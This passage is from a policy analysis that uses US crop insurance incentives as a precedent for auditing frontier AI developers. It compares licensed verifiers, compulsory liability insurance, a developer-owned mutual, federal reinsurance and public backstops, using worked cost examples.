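The last of the six premises is that a verifier of frontier AI would have a reason to be strict. In crop insurance, the approved insurance provider (AIP) checks the farmer and bears part of the cost if it pays the farmer too much. The Federal Crop Insurance Corporation (FCIC) sets that share in the Standard Reinsurance Agreement, a one-year contract with each company. The current version took effect in July 2026.

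### What an AIP loses by being lenient

An AIP can't turn away an eligible farmer it distrusts or charge that farmer more, but it can choose how much of the risk to keep. In each state, it divides its policies between two funds. It keeps at least 35% of the premiums and losses on policies in the Commercial Fund, and 20% on those in the Assigned Risk Fund.

The FCIC then takes a share of the AIP's remaining gain or loss that depends on the loss ratio, which is claims as a percentage of premiums. Finally, the FCIC takes 6.5% of the AIP's combined gain or loss from all states.

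The table shows how much an AIP would lose if it overpaid a farmer by $100, assuming it keeps all of its Commercial Fund business and buys no private reinsurance. On an Iowa policy in that fund, at a loss ratio between 100% and 160%, it would lose $100 × 0.65 × 0.935, or about $61.

| AIP's loss ratio in the state | Commercial Fund, Iowa | Commercial Fund, Texas | Assigned Risk Fund, any state |
|---|---|---|---|
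| Below 50% | $5 | $5 | $0.56 |
| 50–65% | $37 | $37 | $2.52 |
| 65–100% | $70 | $91 | $4.21 |
| 100–160% | $61 | $40 | $1.40 |
| 160–220% | $42 | $19 | $1.12 |
| 220–500% | $9 | $5 | $0.56 |
| Above 500% | $0 | $0 | $0 |

AIPs therefore have a strong reason to be strict about claims in an ordinary year, at least in the Commercial Fund. They have much less reason in a severe drought, when their adjusters are busiest. They can also put the policies they expect to do worst into the Assigned Risk Fund, up to 75% of their premiums in a state. An AIP may then lose only a dollar or two of each $100 it overpays to the farmers it trusts least.

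The Government Accountability Office raised this concern in 2005, when it found that companies bore so little risk on some policies that they might lack a strong incentive to do their job. The industry replies in Crop Insurance in America's *What Steps Do Crop Insurers Take To Ensure Taxpayer Dollars Are Used* that companies share the risk on every policy and so have a financial reason to adjust losses accurately. That is true, but $1.40 out of $100 is a very small share.

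Penalties probably matter more for those policies. If an AIP breaks the FCIC's procedures and overpays a claim, it must repay the whole overpayment once the FCIC establishes the correct amount. Suppose an AIP overpays a farmer in the Assigned Risk Fund by $20,000 in a year when its loss ratio is 130%. The overpayment costs the AIP about $280 if it goes undetected and $20,000 if the FCIC detects it. A 5% chance of detection therefore adds an expected cost of about $1,000. For a pattern of failures, the FCIC can also take back everything it paid the AIP to administer the affected policies. But these penalties don't apply when an adjuster follows every procedure and gives the farmer the benefit of the doubt.

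An AIP also has a reason to keep its customers happy. The government pays it 18.5% of the premium to administer most revenue policies and 21.9% for most other policies based on the farm's own yield. On the 500-acre farm with a premium of $31.59 an acre, 18.5% comes to about $2,900 a year, much of which may go to the agent. Because every AIP charges the same premium, a farmer who dislikes a strict adjuster can switch companies without paying more.

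In 2022 the insurance companies received about $2.2 billion from the government for administration and made $1.5 billion in underwriting gains, according to GAO. From 2011 to 2022, their average return on the premiums they kept was 16.8%, compared with a market rate of 10.2%. Their gains averaged $1.4 billion a year and would have averaged about $850 million at the market rate.

GAO's *Crop Insurance* recommends that Congress repeal a 2014 rule that stops new versions of the agreement from reducing the companies' expected gains. GAO reports that Congress had not acted on this by February 2026.

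Farmers choose their AIP, much as AI developers might choose their auditors. Shared losses, fixed premiums and government reviews limit how far an AIP can go to please a farmer, though they did not prevent the Kentucky tobacco fraud.

### What the government gets for the subsidy

From 2016 to 2025, farmers paid about $53 billion in premiums and collected $113 billion in claims, or $2.14 for every dollar they paid. Those totals come from the annual figures in *Cashing in on Crop Insurance* (2026) by Taxpayers for Common Sense, which campaigns against wasteful spending. Farmers in Iowa, Illinois and Indiana routinely collect less than they pay, while those in Texas and Oklahoma almost always collect more.

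The subsidy draws farmers into the programme and gives the government something to withhold. Since the 2014 farm bill, farmers have risked losing the subsidy if they grow crops on highly erodible land without an approved conservation system, or drain a wetland to grow crops. Those who lose it can still buy the insurance but must pay the full premium. On the 500-acre farm, losing a 60% subsidy would cost about $9,500 a year.

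This condition mainly protects soil, water and wildlife, and a farmer can break it without raising the chance of an insurance claim that year. A government could similarly use an AI subsidy to require precautions that protect the public, even if they did little to reduce insurance claims.

But a premium subsidy would hardly influence a large AI developer. A 60% subsidy on a $3 million premium for $50 million of coverage would be worth $1.8 million. OpenAI, with annual revenue of about $50 billion, takes in that much in about 19 minutes.

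### What would make a developer accept an audit

Customers could refuse to buy from an unaudited developer. A bank has good reason to ask whether an AI agent will leak its records, but less reason to pay for protection against an attack on somebody else. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that Underwriters Laboratories' tests remain strict, even though manufacturers now pay for them, because the people who buy the products are usually the people a fault would hurt. Much of the harm from frontier AI, by contrast, could fall on people who never bought anything from the developer.

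A government could require audits by law. That would cover developers whose customers don't care about audits, but lawmakers would have to decide what counts as passing or find someone else to decide.

A government could instead offer developers protection from tort liability, the duty to compensate people they wrongfully harm. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, proposed this in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) for developers who choose to have a private body certify them.

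Such a shield could be worth far more than the audit costs. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion of harm for which it would otherwise be liable. A full shield would save it an average of $20 million a year, 20 times the price of a $1 million audit. If the audit reduced the chance to 0.8%, the average harm would fall to $16 million a year, but the victims would bear all of it unless someone else compensated them.

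Weil adds that a developer with a shield only needs to do whatever earns the certificate, whereas one that could be sued has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

### Licensed verifiers

Several recent proposals rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to audit developers against safety outcomes. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the underlying idea as "regulatory markets", and the nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. Weil describes how far governments had got by late July 2026:

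| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Requires the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, which report to federal overseers | Introduced in July 2026 |
| SB 813 (California) | Shields developers from tort liability if they meet the standards of an accredited private body | Failed in the 2026 session |
| Connecticut's AI law | Lets the state approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates help a developer in court without fully shielding it | Enacted in spring 2026 as a multiyear pilot |
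| Virginia's study | Directs a state commission to study the use of IVOs | Under way |

The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first. Democrats won both houses in November. "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" (Transformer, November 2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

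Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill in Congress that would not require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress ("Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash", The Next Web, October 2026). Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would override some state laws.

The main objection to IVOs is that the developer usually chooses and pays them. Weil compares them with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling securities could look for the agency that would give the best rating.

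Suppose careless practices raise the annual chance of a serious accident at a developer from 1% to 2%, and the developer will replace any verifier that objects. An IVO that stays silent keeps a $5 million annual fee. If an accident would cost the IVO a licence worth $100 million, the extra risk costs it an average of $1 million a year, which is less than the fee it would lose by objecting. An insurer that would owe $1 billion after an accident would expect to pay an extra $10 million a year in claims. Unless it earned more than that from the developer, it would do better to demand changes, raise the premium or lose the customer.

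Supporters of IVOs reply that the government can revoke the licence of a lenient one. Weil doubts this would work, because a government with enough expertise to police the IVOs would have less need of them. But officials could repeat only some of the audits. If they repeated one in five, reliably caught any IVO that had kept quiet and revoked its licence, keeping quiet would cost the IVO in the example $20 million on average. With five frontier developers, officials would repeat about one audit a year.

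Officials would also have to be willing to revoke a licence even when few IVOs might be left. A government could avoid part of the problem by assigning an IVO to each developer and paying it from a fund that all developers contribute to. The IVO would still have no money at stake in an accident, but it couldn't win business by being lenient.

### Compulsory liability insurance

Weil would instead require developers to buy liability insurance and let the insurers do the verifying. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims. An insurer could hire the same kinds of specialists an IVO would, or pay an independent firm to evaluate the developer. Either way, the evaluator would answer to a company that loses money if the evaluation is wrong.

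Weil's model is car insurance, which nearly every US state requires. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Those insurers want accurate ratings because they pay for accidents.

Policies would last a year and cover the developer as a whole, which partly answers the worry that models change too fast to insure. Some events would trigger a new assessment during the year, such as starting a frontier training run or publishing previously private model weights. Insurers would also charge more for risks they couldn't judge.

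The insurer would have much more power than an AIP because it could refuse to cover a developer. If insurance were compulsory, a developer that nobody would insure could not legally operate. Weil accepts that result. If a company has to slow down because it can't afford the premium for its practices, the system is steering it away from activities that aren't worth their risk.

But a refusal might also reflect a shortage of insurance. The largest specialist policy available is about $50 million, so a law that suddenly required $1 billion could stop careful developers as well as careless ones. Weil points out that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had a history of losses. For reactors, though, they had help from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited the operators' liability and put government money behind the private cover.

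Weil also argues that the government wouldn't need to judge which models are safe. It would still need some expertise to set the minimum cover. If that minimum were $100 million, the insurer would have little reason to investigate a danger that could cost billions.

Having money at stake doesn't guarantee that an insurer will check carefully. Cyber insurers pay claims, yet Schwarcz and Wolff found that competition pushes them towards simple questionnaires. Weil acknowledges that bearing risk is necessary but not sufficient, and proposes requiring developers to bear part of each loss and insurers to hold enough capital.

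### An insurer owned by the developers

A mutual is an insurer owned by its customers, so they share its gains and losses. Trout and colleagues cite the Philadelphia Contributionship, which Benjamin Franklin helped found in 1752. It insured houses against fire, encouraged owners to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual for frontier AI developers that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool their safety research. All three authors work for AIUC, which could benefit if governments used insurance to regulate AI. Trout's research on the subject predates the job and AIUC did not fund it, according to a note on *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026).

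Suppose five developers own equal shares of a mutual insurer and one of them causes a $10 billion loss. If they divide the cost equally, each pays $2 billion. The four that did nothing wrong together pay $8 billion, so they have a strong reason to inspect their rival before a loss occurs. They also employ many of the people best able to carry out the inspection.

The developer at fault pays only $2 billion of the $10 billion, so it has less reason to take care. The mutual would need to offset that with a large deductible or a higher premium for riskier members. If the mutual already had reserves, each member would pay less after an accident and have less reason to watch the others.

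Members might also go easy on each other, since a rule that slows one developer would probably slow them all. Larger members could also write standards that a startup can't afford to meet. Confidentiality would be a problem too. Anthropic redacted much of METR's November assessment to avoid helping other developers, and would probably not want those developers' staff to read the full version. A mutual could employ its own inspectors and keep rivals' staff away from the most sensitive evidence, but it would then benefit less from its members' expertise.

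Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes Benjamin Gil Friedman's proposal to make frontier developers jointly responsible for harm that the developer at fault can't pay for. This would give developers a reason to monitor each other and might lead them to form a mutual insurer voluntarily, as many of the largest US law firms have done even though the firms compete and could buy ordinary insurance.

Trout would prefer catastrophe cover to be compulsory and wants a single insurer to provide it, because that insurer wouldn't have to worry about losing a developer to a more lenient one. Developers could not use their own captive insurers instead.

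### Stetler's three tiers

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes mandatory private liability insurance for frontier developers, an industry pool for recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and federal reinsurance for the rarest and largest losses. The paper relies on past programmes in which federal support helped private insurance markets function. An earlier version lists crop insurance among these programmes, along with nuclear power, terrorism, floods and medical malpractice.

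Crop insurance is a good precedent for the federal tier. Private insurers could not fund the claims from a regional drought alone. They now sell multiperil policies in farming areas across the country because the government takes most of the loss in a terrible year.

Crop insurance is a weaker precedent for Stetler's hope of making AI safer without prescriptive rules. The government writes the policy, sets the premium and tells adjusters how to photograph a field. It needs those rules partly because it bears so much of the loss. A government that reinsured AI developers would have a similar reason to set detailed conditions.

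The table compares the four AI designs with crop insurance. Some details of the mutual and of Stetler's plan would depend on the rules that members or lawmakers chose.

| Design | Who pays the verifier? | Who loses if the verifier is wrong? | Who may refuse cover? | Who bears the largest losses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop insurance | Mostly the government | The AIP and the government | The AIP can't refuse an eligible farmer | The government |
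| Licensed IVOs | The developer | Victims and the developer; the IVO risks its licence | Nobody, because an IVO issues certificates, not insurance | Victims, once the developer runs out of money or has a shield |
| Weil's compulsory insurance | The insurer, out of the developer's premium | The insurer, up to the policy limit | The insurer | Other developers and the government, if lawmakers add those layers |
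| The mutual | The member developers | All the members | Probably the mutual | The members until their money runs out, then victims or the government |
| Stetler's three tiers | Probably the insurers, out of developers' premiums | Private insurers, then the industry pool | Probably the private insurers | The government |

### Losses too large for any insurer

An insurer has little reason to worry about losses beyond what it has agreed to pay. Suppose a developer has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and its insurer covers up to $1 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $1 million. Weil concedes that for such risks the insurer may have no more at stake than a paid auditor. The proposed remedy is to make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and have the government keep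 monitoring the risks that premiums don't reflect.

The United States already has special arrangements to cover losses from nuclear accidents and terrorism. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the nuclear system as three layers. Private insurance pays about the first $500 million, and reactor operators together pay up to about $13 billion more, whichever operator had the accident. Losses above that are left to the government. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, insurers pay a deductible, then the government pays 80% of their further losses, and total payouts stop at $100 billion a year. Nuclear power is the closer match for AI. A reactor operator can do a lot to prevent an accident and helps pay for other operators' accidents, whereas the owner of an office tower can do little to stop a terrorist attack.

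Both systems would be far too small for the worst AI disasters. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. The terrorism limit would cover about 0.6% of that, and the two paid layers of the nuclear system would cover less than 0.1%. Congress could raise the limits, but no fund can undo mass deaths, and a severe enough disaster might leave no working courts to award compensation.

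A public backstop could also make developers less careful. Suppose a developer could pay for a $50 billion accident and has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing one each year. A precaution that halves that chance would save the developer an average of $25 million a year, so it would be worth buying at $15 million a year. If the government promised to pay everything above $10 billion for free, the precaution would save the developer only $5 million a year and would no longer be worth its price. The backstop would have less effect on how careful a startup with $20 million is, because the startup could never have paid for such an accident. It would still help the startup's victims.

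The government could charge for the backstop. Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes premiums that reflect each developer's risk, with the revenue going to safety research. In the example, the government's share of the expected loss is $40 million a year, and the precaution would reduce it to $20 million. If the premium fell by the same $20 million, the developer would again save $25 million in all and would buy the precaution.

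But the government would have to know that the precaution halved the risk. Trout would have private forecasters compete to provide the best estimates. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) similarly argues for putting a cost on severe AI risks now, as insurers must already do for terrorist attacks that have never happened. Such estimates might be good enough to charge a developer something for the backstop, but they would be a weak basis for reducing that charge by $20 million because of one particular precaution.

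Trout also wants the scheme to expire unless lawmakers renew it, or to make developers take on more of the risk over time. CSIS, whose research Fathom sponsored, proposes combining licensed IVOs with a staged backstop like the nuclear one. Requiring an audit before a developer could use the backstop would give the government something to withhold, as the premium subsidy does in farming. This would work only if developers valued the backstop, and withholding it after an accident could leave the victims unpaid.

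Weil also argues that many precautions that reduce ordinary claims would help prevent catastrophes, so an insurer could reduce the risk of even those losses it can't pay for. Better security makes it harder to steal a model, and better containment might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. Insurance would do less to reduce dangers that seldom cause smaller losses. An insurer that paid only for leaked data and deleted files would have little reason to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.
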